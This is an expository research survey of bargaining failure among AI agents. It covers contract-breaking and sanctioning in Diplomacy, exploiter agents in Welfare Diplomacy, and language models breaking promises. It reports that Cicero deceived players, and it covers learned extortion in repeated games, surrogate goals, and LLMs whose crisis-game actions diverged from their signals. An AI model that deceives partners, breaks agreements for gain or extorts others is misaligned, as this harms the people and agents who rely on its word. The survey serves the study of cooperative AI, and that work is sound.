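With binding contracts, negotiating agents won up to 1.56 times as often as silent ones under the peace protocol and up to 2.49 times as often under the other protocol. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. If the larger ratio comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, and the win rates add up to 100%, each negotiator won about 15.6% of games and the silent agent 6.3%. Seven equal players would each win 14.3%, so the negotiators gained just over one percentage point each, all from the silent agent's share.

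### Breaking contracts and punishing breaches

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated type, the conditional deviator, negotiates like the other agents but assumes that its partner will keep the contract. It compares its best move under the contract with its best move overall, and breaks the contract if it expects any gain from doing so. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

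The researchers tested two defences. One type of agent refuses all further deals with a player that has broken a contract with it. The other, a sanctioning agent, also tries to make that player lose. For the rest of the game, it chooses the move with the highest value of

*V*<sub>i</sub> − α*V*<sub>j</sub>

where *V*<sub>i</sub> is its own chance of winning, *V*<sub>j</sub> is the deviator's, and α is the weight on punishment, which was 1 in the experiments. Suppose one move leaves the agent with a 20% chance and the deviator with 15%, while another leaves them with 18% and 10%. An ordinary agent picks the first. A sanctioning agent picks the second, giving up 2 points to cost the deviator 5.

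Refusing further deals greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some groups reversed it. Sanctions worked even better, and when sanctioning agents made up most of the players, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

These deviators broke contracts early and for small gains, so they were easy to deter. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a learned deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach exceeds one threshold and its opponents' ability to retaliate falls below another. They tried many pairs of thresholds in games against six sanctioning agents. The table shows the results for the best pair under each protocol.

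| | Peace contracts | Contracts fixing all orders |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often the deviator won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Deviator's win rate in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The 1.7% advantage is tiny, with the deviator winning about 14.5% of games and each sanctioning agent 14.3%. The deviator waited for positions in which it was likely to do well, so the win rates in the last row do not measure the benefit of cheating.

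Sanctions thus led agents to keep nearly all their agreements, but the remaining breaches came when punishment was weakest. Fearon's gunslingers are the extreme case of weak punishment. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also tend to keep promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

Punishing another agent also puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so a sanctioning agent might do better if it stopped. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, and suggested that repeated games against the same opponents might make cooperation more stable. Their agents could also detect breaches unusually easily, because each contract listed the permitted moves and everyone could see the moves afterwards.

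A stronger inclination to punish is also dangerous because, as α grows, the agent cares less about winning and more about making the other side lose. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor proposes studying whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it excessively punitive.

### A version in which all seven can gain

Mukobi and colleagues changed Diplomacy's scoring to measure cooperation among all the players. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player receives points every winter equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A player with five centres and three units gets two points, or five if it disbands all three units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, nobody wins outright, and each player tries to maximise its own points.

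Disarming earns a player points but leaves its centres undefended. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, everyone disarming in the same winter can be an equilibrium if the others punish any player that cheats. The exception is disarming two years before the end, when a cheat has time to seize centres but the others do not have enough time to retaliate. The earlier everyone disarms, the more points they all get.

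The players may also disagree about who gets which centre. In a second simplified board, two players can reach the same neutral centre, and for each player there is an efficient equilibrium in which that player gets it. The researchers expected similar disputes in the Balkans, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy can all reach neutral centres.

They tested six language models, with seven copies of the same model in each game. They scored each game by the geometric mean of the players' yearly points, which is zero if any player gets none. Under the best possible policy, the players take the neutral centres peacefully and disband every unit in the first winter. Six players then have five centres and one has four, for a score of about 4.84.

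GPT-4 scored highest, followed by Claude 2.0. Only these two models did better than random play, and both fell short of the best policy. Claude Instant 1.2 scored lowest. Scores improved when the models could exchange more messages. Players stole far fewer centres from each other than in the standard game. Each condition had only five games, so small differences may be due to chance.

The high scores depended on nobody cheating. To test this, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that starts by playing like GPT-4. Once the other players have ten or fewer units in total, or after three years, it switches to a conquest policy trained on standard Diplomacy. When it holds more than ten centres, or two years remain, it disarms again to collect points. A single exploiter was able to benefit by harming the other players. The models often kept disarming while a neighbour was attacking, and still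 described that neighbour as peaceful.

The size of the exploiter's gain is uncertain. Mukobi and colleagues took the largest gain among five powers, each of which played only one game as the exploiter, so luck could have inflated the result. But a better exploiter could have gained more. When two players exploited the others, each exploiter's measured gain was smaller because the two had to share the conquests.

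GPT-4 also avoided the bargaining problem the game was meant to pose. In one game, Austria and Turkey both planned to take Bulgaria, and Austria gave it up as soon as Turkey mentioned its plan. Yielding this readily prevents a clash between copies of GPT-4, but it does not show that the model could reach a compromise with a partner that insisted.

### Language models since 2025

Playing standard Diplomacy no longer requires a specially trained system. In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play with free conversation by combining a language model trained on human games with a separate planner. Its developers said it would never intentionally backstab its allies. *AI Deception* (2023) examined the game transcripts and argued that Cicero had broken deals and planned some deceptions in advance.

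In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that turns the board into text so that general language models can play the full game. A model with 24 billion parameters could finish a game for about a dollar. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, and larger models generally did better.

They also had GPT-4o identify France's promises and check whether France kept them in its next orders. Over eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The table shows the percentage broken for each type of promise.

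| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 25.3 | 10.4 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| Not to attack | 34.1 | 18.9 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| To join an attack | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| To support a unit | 74.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but incompetence may explain much of this pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order to keep a promise of support. The game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders in the main test, and support orders were often invalid. A failure to act counted as a broken promise, whatever its cause. The judging was also imperfect. On a sample of 50 messages, judges using the same model at different settings agreed 84% of the time.

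A model's average breach rate also depends on the kinds of promises it makes. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were to join attacks, compared with a quarter of Qwen3's. If Qwen3 had made Kimi K2's mix of promises but broken each kind at its own rate, it would have broken about 48% of them instead of 44%.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used Welfare Diplomacy to study translation. Seven copies of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model played four-year games, some in one language and some with a translation program between two groups. Meaningful messages produced higher welfare than silence or random messages, as in the 2023 experiments. Translation affected failed orders and clashes between units more than it affected welfare.

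In 46 cases, the program translated "disarmament" as its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes (a correlation of 0.34), but the errors may not have caused the clashes. Mohammed and colleagues did not measure exploitability, and no later study seems to have repeated the 2023 test with stronger models, so it is unclear whether newer models would defend themselves better than GPT-4 did.

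Other recent projects keep the single-winner rule. *DipLLM* (2025) trains a language model for the version without messages, so there are no agreements to break. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) moves the game to ancient China, with seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents competing to control 14 of the 27 supply centres.

### Finding the cause of a failed deal

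If player A attacks player B after promising peace, A may have lied from the start, received a better offer from player C, or misjudged the position. If A is a language model, it may also have misunderstood the promise or written the wrong order. Counting broken promises cannot show which of these happened.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) has language models announce their moves publicly before playing a one-shot game with known payoffs. These games are much simpler than Diplomacy, so the researchers can list every possible set of announcements in advance, find each opportunity to break a promise, and calculate who would benefit. Diplomacy has too many possible moves for this, and the value of a move depends on how the rest of the game unfolds.

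Kramár and colleagues came closer than the language-model studies to measuring how much value players lose together when promises fail, because their contracts were precise and the same agents could play with or without enforcement. But they measured shares of wins, which always add up to the same total, so they could identify who gains from broken promises but not the players' combined loss.

Adding their contracts to Welfare Diplomacy would supply that measure. An experimenter could run the same agents with binding and non-binding disarmament agreements and compare the points they earn. The contracts would have to last several years instead of one turn, since a promise to disarm is worth little if it expires before the neighbours can attack. This design would still not test hidden strength, because every player can see every unit on the board.

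## Threat and extortion games

In Diplomacy, sanctioning agents lowered their own chances of winning to punish a player that had broken a contract. An agent willing to harm itself to hurt another player can also use threats to extract a concession from a player that has broken no contract. If the player refuses and the agent carries out its threat, both end up worse off than if there had been no threat, so bargaining has failed.

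### A threat that hurts both sides

Clifton included a simple threat game in his 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A threatener demands resources from a target and can commit to harming the target if refused. The target can commit to giving in or to refusing. The table lists the target's payoff first, then the threatener's.

| | Threatener makes a threat | Threatener does nothing |
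|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

When the target gives in, it transfers 5 points to the threatener, which leaves their combined payoff unchanged. When it refuses, the two sides lose a combined 12 points. The sum of payoffs therefore falls when a threat is carried out, but it is zero both for a pair at peace and for a pair in which one side always gives in.

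If the target gives in with probability *q*, a threat gains the threatener 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 7*q* − 2, on average. Threatening is worthwhile only if *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%, so a rational threatener won't threaten a target known to give in less often than that. Once the threatener has committed itself, though, the target loses 10 by refusing and only 5 by giving in. The game has one equilibrium in which the threatener threatens and the target gives in, and another in which the target would refuse and the threatener does nothing. If each side commits to its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the target refuses and the threatener has to carry out its threat.

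Without a binding commitment, the threatener would do 2 points better by not carrying out the threat after a refusal. A target that foresees this will refuse, so a single threat between rational players should achieve nothing. Clifton suggests that threats might still work because the threatener may have a reputation to protect, may have removed its option to back down, or may have learned the human habit of accepting a loss to punish someone, as people do when they refuse unfair ultimatum offers. The target does better to give in whenever it thinks the threatener is more than 50% likely to follow through.

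The cost of carrying out a threat matters as much as the likelihood of carrying it out. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Her threat pays if Bob gives in with probability above one third. If Bob is certain to retaliate with a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500, and the threshold rises to 71%. Retaliating would cost Bob $1,000, so the prospect of it affects Alice's decision only if she believes he would do it.

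### Repeating the threat

Clifton's agenda does not analyse a repeated version of the game, but the payoffs are enough to work one out. Suppose the threatener makes a threat every round, carries it out after each refusal, and stops for good after *n* refusals. Both sides have the same discount factor, *d*. A target that always gives in loses 5/(1 − *d*) in total, and one that always refuses loses 10(1 − *d*<sup>*n*</sup>)/(1 − *d*). Refusing is therefore better when

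*d*<sup>*n*</sup> > 1/2

Similarly, if the target will refuse *m* times and then give in for good, the threatener gains by persisting when 5*d*<sup>*m*</sup> > 2(1 − *d*<sup>*m*</sup>), that is, when *d*<sup>*m*</sup> > 2/7.

| Discount factor | Most refusals worthwhile for the target, if the threatener then stops | Most refusals worth enduring for the threatener, if the target then gives in |
|---|---|---|
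| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 124 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a target that expects the threatener to stop after five refusals should refuse, and a threatener that expects the target to give in after five refusals should persist. If both hold these expectations, they go through at least five rounds of losses before either learns it was wrong. The threatener can justify waiting longer than the target because it loses little by following through compared with what it gains from success. If it lost 5 instead of 2 by following through, both could justify waiting equally long.

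### The faster learner loses

Learning agents start with no expectations about when the other side will stop and find out by trying, so the result depends on which agent adapts first.

In a very simple model with two learners, the threatener makes a threat with probability *p* and carries out every threat that the target refuses, while the target gives in to a threat with probability *q*. After each round, both shift their probabilities in the direction that raises their average payoff for a single round, and the shift is larger when the effect on the payoff is larger. Raising *p* changes the threatener's payoff at a rate of 7*q* − 2, and raising *q* changes the target's payoff at a rate of 5*p*. The target therefore learns to give in whenever it meets threats, while the threatener learns to stop threatening as long as *q* is below 2/7. If the threats die out before *q* reaches 2/7, the two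 end up at peace. Otherwise, the threatener learns to threaten every time and the target learns to give in every time.

For a target that refuses everything at first, extortion takes over if the threatener's initial probability of making a threat is above

√(4*s*/35)

where *s* is the threatener's learning speed divided by the target's. At equal speeds the critical probability is 34%. It rises to 68% if the threatener learns four times as fast, because it is quicker to notice that its threats are failing. If the target learns four times as fast, it falls to 17%. Each side does better when the other is the one that adapts.

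Exploration makes things worse because it harms both players. The threatener can learn whether the target will yield only by making threats and taking a loss when the target refuses, and the target can learn whether the threatener will stop only by suffering the harm. Researchers often have agents keep choosing some actions at random throughout training. Suppose the pair has reached peace but the threatener still makes a random threat in 5% of rounds. Refusing cannot deter random threats, so giving in is always the better reply to them. If the target's probability of giving in moves by 0.001 times the effect on its payoff, that probability rises from zero to 2/7 in about 1,140 rounds. By then the threatener has carried out about 49 threats, and from that point on it has a reason to make threats deliberately.

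The example assumes that the threatener always follows through. If following through is a separate choice, a learner that looks only at the current round will learn to stop, because following through loses 2 points and gains nothing in that round. To learn that it can be worthwhile, the agent has to connect that loss with concessions many rounds later. The target must also be able to remember earlier threats, or the threatener can't build a reputation with it.

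### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of what researchers know about learned extortion comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in this game can use a fixed strategy to link the two players' average payoffs so that it always gains more than its partner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu et al., 2022) calls these strategies zero-determinant (ZD) extortion.

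In the version of the game used earlier, where each player loses 1 point under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. Suppose the extortioner always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains an average of 1.43 (5/7 of 2) in the next round. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, which gives it an average of −1.57 per round and the extortioner −0.71. Compared with the −2 of mutual defection, the extortioner gains 1.29 and its partner 0.43, exactly a third as much. This three-to-one ratio holds however often the partner cooperates. If the extortioner always returned cooperation, its strategy would be tit-for-tat and the gains would be equal.

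Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, learned to play this way without instruction. Unlike LOLA, which accounts for only one learning step ahead and requires a mathematical model of the partner, M-FOS treats each whole game as a single move in a longer game. It chooses a policy, lets the partner play against it and learn, then chooses the next policy, and its reward is the total over the whole sequence. It therefore requires only observations of the partner's behavior, and it can take a loss now to influence what the partner does much later.

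The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that M-FOS averaged better than −1, the payoff from mutual cooperation, against every other learning method in the comparison. In a harder test, the partner could see M-FOS's next policy and had time to find a nearly perfect reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. The two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, a pattern characteristic of ZD extortion. The average also matches the three-to-one strategy above, though other strategies could produce the same score.

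The partner's ability to find the best reply did not protect it, because the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions a similar argument that a player that can predict its opponent perfectly may be at a disadvantage, since the opponent can commit itself and rely on the player to predict that commitment.

Two copies of M-FOS cooperated with each other, and M-FOS also led other learners to full cooperation when its reward was the average of both players' payoffs. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports the same contrast with another method. Agents that took their partners' learning into account extorted ordinary learners when trained only against them, but learned to cooperate in mixed groups, where they also met each other. They first learned to shape the ordinary learners' behaviour, which also made defecting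 against one another unprofitable.

*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) compared extortionate and generous computer programs in 32 games each against human players, and the extortionate programs did better. But some people respond to extortion in ways that hurt both themselves and the extortioner, which may lead the extortioner to soften its terms. Lu and colleagues did not see this response in the learning agents they trained M-FOS against, except possibly in other copies of M-FOS.

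### Why a costly threat is different

An extortioner in the Prisoner's Dilemma punishes its partner by defecting, which earns it an extra point in that round whatever the partner does. In Clifton's game, a threatener that punishes its target loses 2 points in that round. A learner can therefore arrive at extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma by starting from defection and adding just enough cooperation to make cooperating worthwhile for its partner, but in Clifton's game it has to learn to punish consistently despite the immediate loss.

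The victims' positions differ too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defines extortion as a threat to make someone worse off than by default unless they hand something over, and notes that the default is often hard to identify. A target that gives in to the threat in Clifton's game ends up with 5 points less than if the threatener had left it alone. The extortioner's partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets −1.57, which is worse than mutual cooperation but better than the mutual defection that ordinary learners reach on their own. If mutual defection is the default, the extortioner's strategy is hard bargaining over a joint gain rather than extortion under this definition.

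The results for M-FOS show that a learner can exploit a partner that adapts to it, but not whether it would learn to make a threat that would hurt the learner itself if carried out. Chicken, another of Lu and colleagues' test games, is a closer test because driving straight at someone who refuses to swerve hurts both drivers. But each driver chooses only once per round, so neither has to decide whether to follow through after seeing a refusal. Chang's bargaining experiments include refusals that hurt the refuser, but these are also weak evidence of learned threats, since random exploration could explain them.

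### A harmless thing to threaten

While at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed a way to make carried-out threats less harmful. The target, or an agent acting for it, adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it does not really care about, such as keeping someone from pressing a harmless button. If the agent responds to threats to press the button exactly as it would to threats against its real interests, the threatener can threaten to press the button instead. If the agent refuses and the threatener presses it, nobody gets hurt.

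Clifton's second table adds a surrogate goal to the threat game. The payoffs below are again the target's and then the threatener's.

| | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target's agent gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| Target's agent refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |

The agent itself scores the bottom-right outcome as −10, so it is equally likely to give in to either threat. The threatener loses slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat, so it has a reason to prefer that one. If the agent gives in half the time, switching to the surrogate threat raises the target's average payoff under threat from −7.5 to −2.5 and the threatener's from 1.5 to 1.55. Threats also become slightly more attractive, which is a drawback for the target. Threatening now benefits the threatener on average if the agent gives in with probability above 27.5%, compared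 with 28.6% before.

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the agent cares about the button. The target would prefer its agent to ignore surrogate threats, since the target loses nothing when the agent refuses them. If the threatener suspects that the agent will ignore them, it will go back to threatening the real goal. Clifton also points out that the reasoning can repeat, because an agent with a surrogate goal might adopt a second one to protect the first. If threatening each new goal took 0.1 less from the threatener's payoff than threatening the last, after ten new goals the threatener would gain on average from a threat whenever the agent gave in with probability above 17%, and the target could end up handing over much more.

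### Agreements that leave the bargaining unchanged

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, the Center on Long-Term Risk's term for a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would have happened without the change.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each of two players can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second 0, but would never do so because swerving always gives a higher payoff. Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will be translated into real actions and payments.

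| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", for instance, the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 points. If both write "dare", a lottery determines whether they crash, with probability 5/12, or swerve.

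The agreement changes every payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5. In general, changing a player's payoffs from *v* to *mv* + *b*, with *m* positive, does not affect which option or gamble that player prefers, even if *m* and *b* differ between players. The players therefore have no reason to play differently. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares one time in six with or without the agreement, but the agreement raises the average payoff from 2.67 to 3.83.

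The agreement has to leave some chance of a crash for players to accept it whatever they expect. If it prevented the crash altogether, so that two players who both dared got 4 each, daring would always be the better choice, and both would dare and get 4. A player who had expected to dare while the other swerved would then lose a point by signing. That player would also refuse to toss a coin over who swerves, since that is worth only 3 on average.

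Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players promise to destroy some of their own payoff, or to trade with an outside party whose gains depend on what the players write down. With outside trades, a safe improvement exists for almost any game in which the total payoff can vary. In tests on randomly generated games, payments between the players were especially effective at making improvements more frequent and larger. The tests involved calculating which agreements exist, not training learning agents. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to the choice between games with several equilibria. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange than fully inspecting an agent's code in advance.

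*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) uses renegotiation to construct safe Pareto improvements. Each agent keeps its original demands, but if the demands clash and both agents are willing to renegotiate, they move to an outcome that is better for both than the conflict. Under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each will choose to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand.

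### Objections

The most serious difficulty is that reducing the losses from a clash can encourage agents to demand more. In the earlier commitment game, where each player could bind itself to take 7 out of 10, the players averaged 4.2 each in the equilibrium where both randomize. Suppose a renegotiation rule now gives each player 3 after a clash instead of zero, the same as a player gets by giving way. Committing is then better than staying flexible if the other player stays flexible, and equally good if the other player commits. If both players therefore always commit, they get 3 each, less than the 4.2 they averaged without the rule.

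The Center on Long-Term Risk has considered two conditions to prevent this. One requires an agent's demands to be the same as if the other side had not taken part. The other, which sounds stricter, requires them to be the same as if the agent had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would not take part. It is still an open question which condition matters. The distinction has practical importance for learning agents because those trained with the fallback in place can learn to rely on it. An experimenter could train agents without the fallback, add it while holding their demands fixed, and then let them continue learning. If demands rise only in the last stage, the fallback has encouraged the increase.

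Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which creates a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Oesterheld has raised another problem, which the Center calls the justification gap. Showing that a change improves on an agent's default strategy does not show that the agent should choose it over every other strategy. In the threat game, a target that has a surrogate goal and always gives in still loses 5, while a target that could convince everyone it would never give in would lose nothing. The surrogate goal has an advantage only if the target can't be sure that such a commitment would work. This uncertainty seems realistic, because the threatener may have committed first.

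### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to give language models the goal of preventing a threatener from burning its own money. Each of their 101 scenarios included an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would have cost.

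The experiment first required prompts that made the models' ordinary behaviour worth copying. Some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones.

The study compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals. The second was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on examples so that it would respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones. The third used three separate prompts: one to detect a surrogate threat, one to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and one to ask for a response to the rewritten text. The fourth was the same, except that a fine-tuned model did the rewriting. In the last two methods, the model that chooses the response receives no indication that the actual threat was harmless.

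To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Two models that each had a 50% chance of giving in would still show an average squared difference of 0.025 from sampling noise, so the researchers used an estimate that corrects for this. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step result excludes GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 scenarios remained.

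The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat. In these, a model should behave as it did before. The three-step method changed the probability of acting to save the money by roughly 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was a little over 5 points for the simple prompt with step-by-step reasoning, about 9 for the fine-tuned models and over 10 for the simple prompt without reasoning. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently mainly because the model refused more questions.

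The experiment tests only how the target responds to threats. No threatener chose between the two threats or learned from the responses, and since both threats cost the same, a rational threatener would have had no reason to switch to the harmless one. The models could only give in or refuse. A target that could also call the police or run a counter-advertisement would need an equivalent response to the threat of burning money, and it isn't obvious what that would be. The fine-tuning also dates from April 2024, so the failures of the simple prompt may be weak evidence about current models.

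### What nobody has tested

There appears to be no published experiment in which agents learn to play a repeated version of Clifton's threat game. In an overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentioned starting a repository of algorithms and learning environments, but did not describe a threat game or report results from one. Under its current agenda, the Center plans to test whether language models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, first in conversations and then in negotiations in environments such as Welfare Diplomacy. It reports informally that current models reason poorly about the subject.

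The missing experiment would be easy to run. The threatener needs one action for making a threat and another for carrying it out after a refusal, and both agents need to remember earlier rounds. An experimenter could vary the learning speeds and how much reward the threatener loses by carrying out a threat, then switch off exploration and count how many threats the trained agents carry out. Pairing agents from different training runs would show what happens when a threatener that has learned to expect payment meets a target that has learned to refuse.

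Adding a surrogate goal would require one more action, a harmless threat that lowers the threatener's payoff by 1.9 instead of 2. The target's training reward would have to count this threat as a loss of 10, since a target trained on its real payoff would soon learn to ignore the threat. The experimenter would record the real payoff separately, and could see whether the threatener switches to the harmless threat and, if so, whether it then makes more threats.

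## Language models in simulated international crises

Many recent experiments on conflict between artificial agents use general-purpose language models that have not been trained on the game. A researcher describes a crisis to the model, assigns it the role of a country or player, and asks what it will do. These simulations often end in war, but that outcome alone does not show that bargaining failed or why.

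### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, by Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford, comes closest to the laboratory experiments with people. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a peaceful opponent is best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst. This ranking matches the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the victim of an attack cannot retaliate, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

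The game lasts at most ten periods, but agents in the baseline version don't know the limit. Three other versions each change one condition. One adds a third agent, one announces that there will be exactly ten periods, and one lets the agents post non-binding public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war, with the figures for individual models calculated from the reported averages and differences. The last column counts only games in which every agent attacked.

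| Version | All models | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | Every agent attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65 | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 34 |
| Third agent | 81 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 41 |
| Known end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Public messages | 43 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 9 |

No model's results went against the overall pattern, although for GPT-5 the effects of a third agent and of messages were each one game in 20. With a third agent, the share of agents that attacked rose from 49% to 62%. War would have become more likely even without that rise, because one attacker is enough to start it.

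If the ranking applies to the whole game, a mutual attack is a bargaining failure as defined here, because both agents would have preferred mutual restraint, whereas a one-sided attack gives the attacker its best outcome and so is not one. Public messages reduced mutual attacks from 27 games to 7, while one-sided attacks went from 25 to 27.

### Peace before the first message

The timing of the wars casts doubt on Chupilkin's claim that the messages helped agents signal their intentions and build trust. Agents could not read each other's messages until the period after they were sent, yet first-period wars fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 in the version with messages. Among the games that got past the first period, war broke out in only 1 of 29 without messages and 1 of 47 with them, so reading the messages could have prevented very few wars.

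The mere prospect of exchanging messages seems to have made the models less likely to attack immediately. They may have predicted that cooperation would be easier later, or they may have treated the mention of messages as a cue that they should cooperate. A version that announces the channel but delivers blank messages would show whether the content matters.

Chupilkin explains the result for the known end by backward induction: attacking is better in the last period whatever the other agent does, so restraint in the ninth period gains nothing, and so on back to the first. The validity of this argument depends on whether payoffs add up over the periods, which the prompt doesn't specify.

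Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in each period, and the agents earn nothing after a war. In the last period, both attack and get 2. In the ninth, an agent that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and the game ends, while mutual restraint gives it 3 in that period and 2 in the last, for a total of 5. Restraint until the last period is therefore an equilibrium, worth 29 points to each agent. Immediate attack by both is also an equilibrium, worth 2 points to each. If the ranking instead applies only to how the game ends, the argument for immediate attack holds.

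Chupilkin left out numbers so that the models would not build their choices on arbitrary values. As a result, theory makes no exact prediction for this game, and the models may have been playing different games. Claude Sonnet compared a "stream" of second-best outcomes with a single best one, which makes sense only if payoffs accumulate.

### What the private explanations add

The models also had to explain each choice in a private log. In one baseline game, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Claude Sonnet explained its choice as a test of whether the two could establish a cooperative pattern. Chupilkin sorted the entries by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 51% of entries contained arguments for cooperating because the end of the game was unknown, and 28% contained arguments for attacking or taking precautions. With a third agent, these shares were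 41% and 34%. Backward induction appeared in 27% of entries when the agents knew when the game would end, up from 1%. Arguments about trust and signalling rose from 5% to 14% of entries when the agents could send messages.

These shares are calculated over entries, so longer games count for more. A peaceful game produces 20 entries and an immediate war only two, so Claude Sonnet, which never fought in the baseline, must have written about 60% of the baseline entries. The prompt also asks for the action first and the reasoning last. A model that follows this order writes its explanation after its choice, so the explanation may justify the choice rather than cause it. Chupilkin warns against treating the logs as direct access to what a model thinks.

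The agents in the game make no offers, and neither has private information about its own strength or costs. They do not dispute the terms of peace, so the game is closer to a social dilemma than to bargaining. Chupilkin leaves private information and enforceable commitments to future work. A version of the game with a binding peace treaty would test for a commitment problem.

### Nuclear crises without a settlement

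*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes a much richer simulation. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the early Cold War. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced a signal and chose an action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The signal did not have to match the action, and the opponent saw both only after the turn. Signals could therefore affect the game only by building or damaging the model's reputation.

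GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude was reliable at low levels of conflict, but when its actions reached the middle of the scale, they went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Its opponents did not adjust, even though the prompt showed them their recent history.

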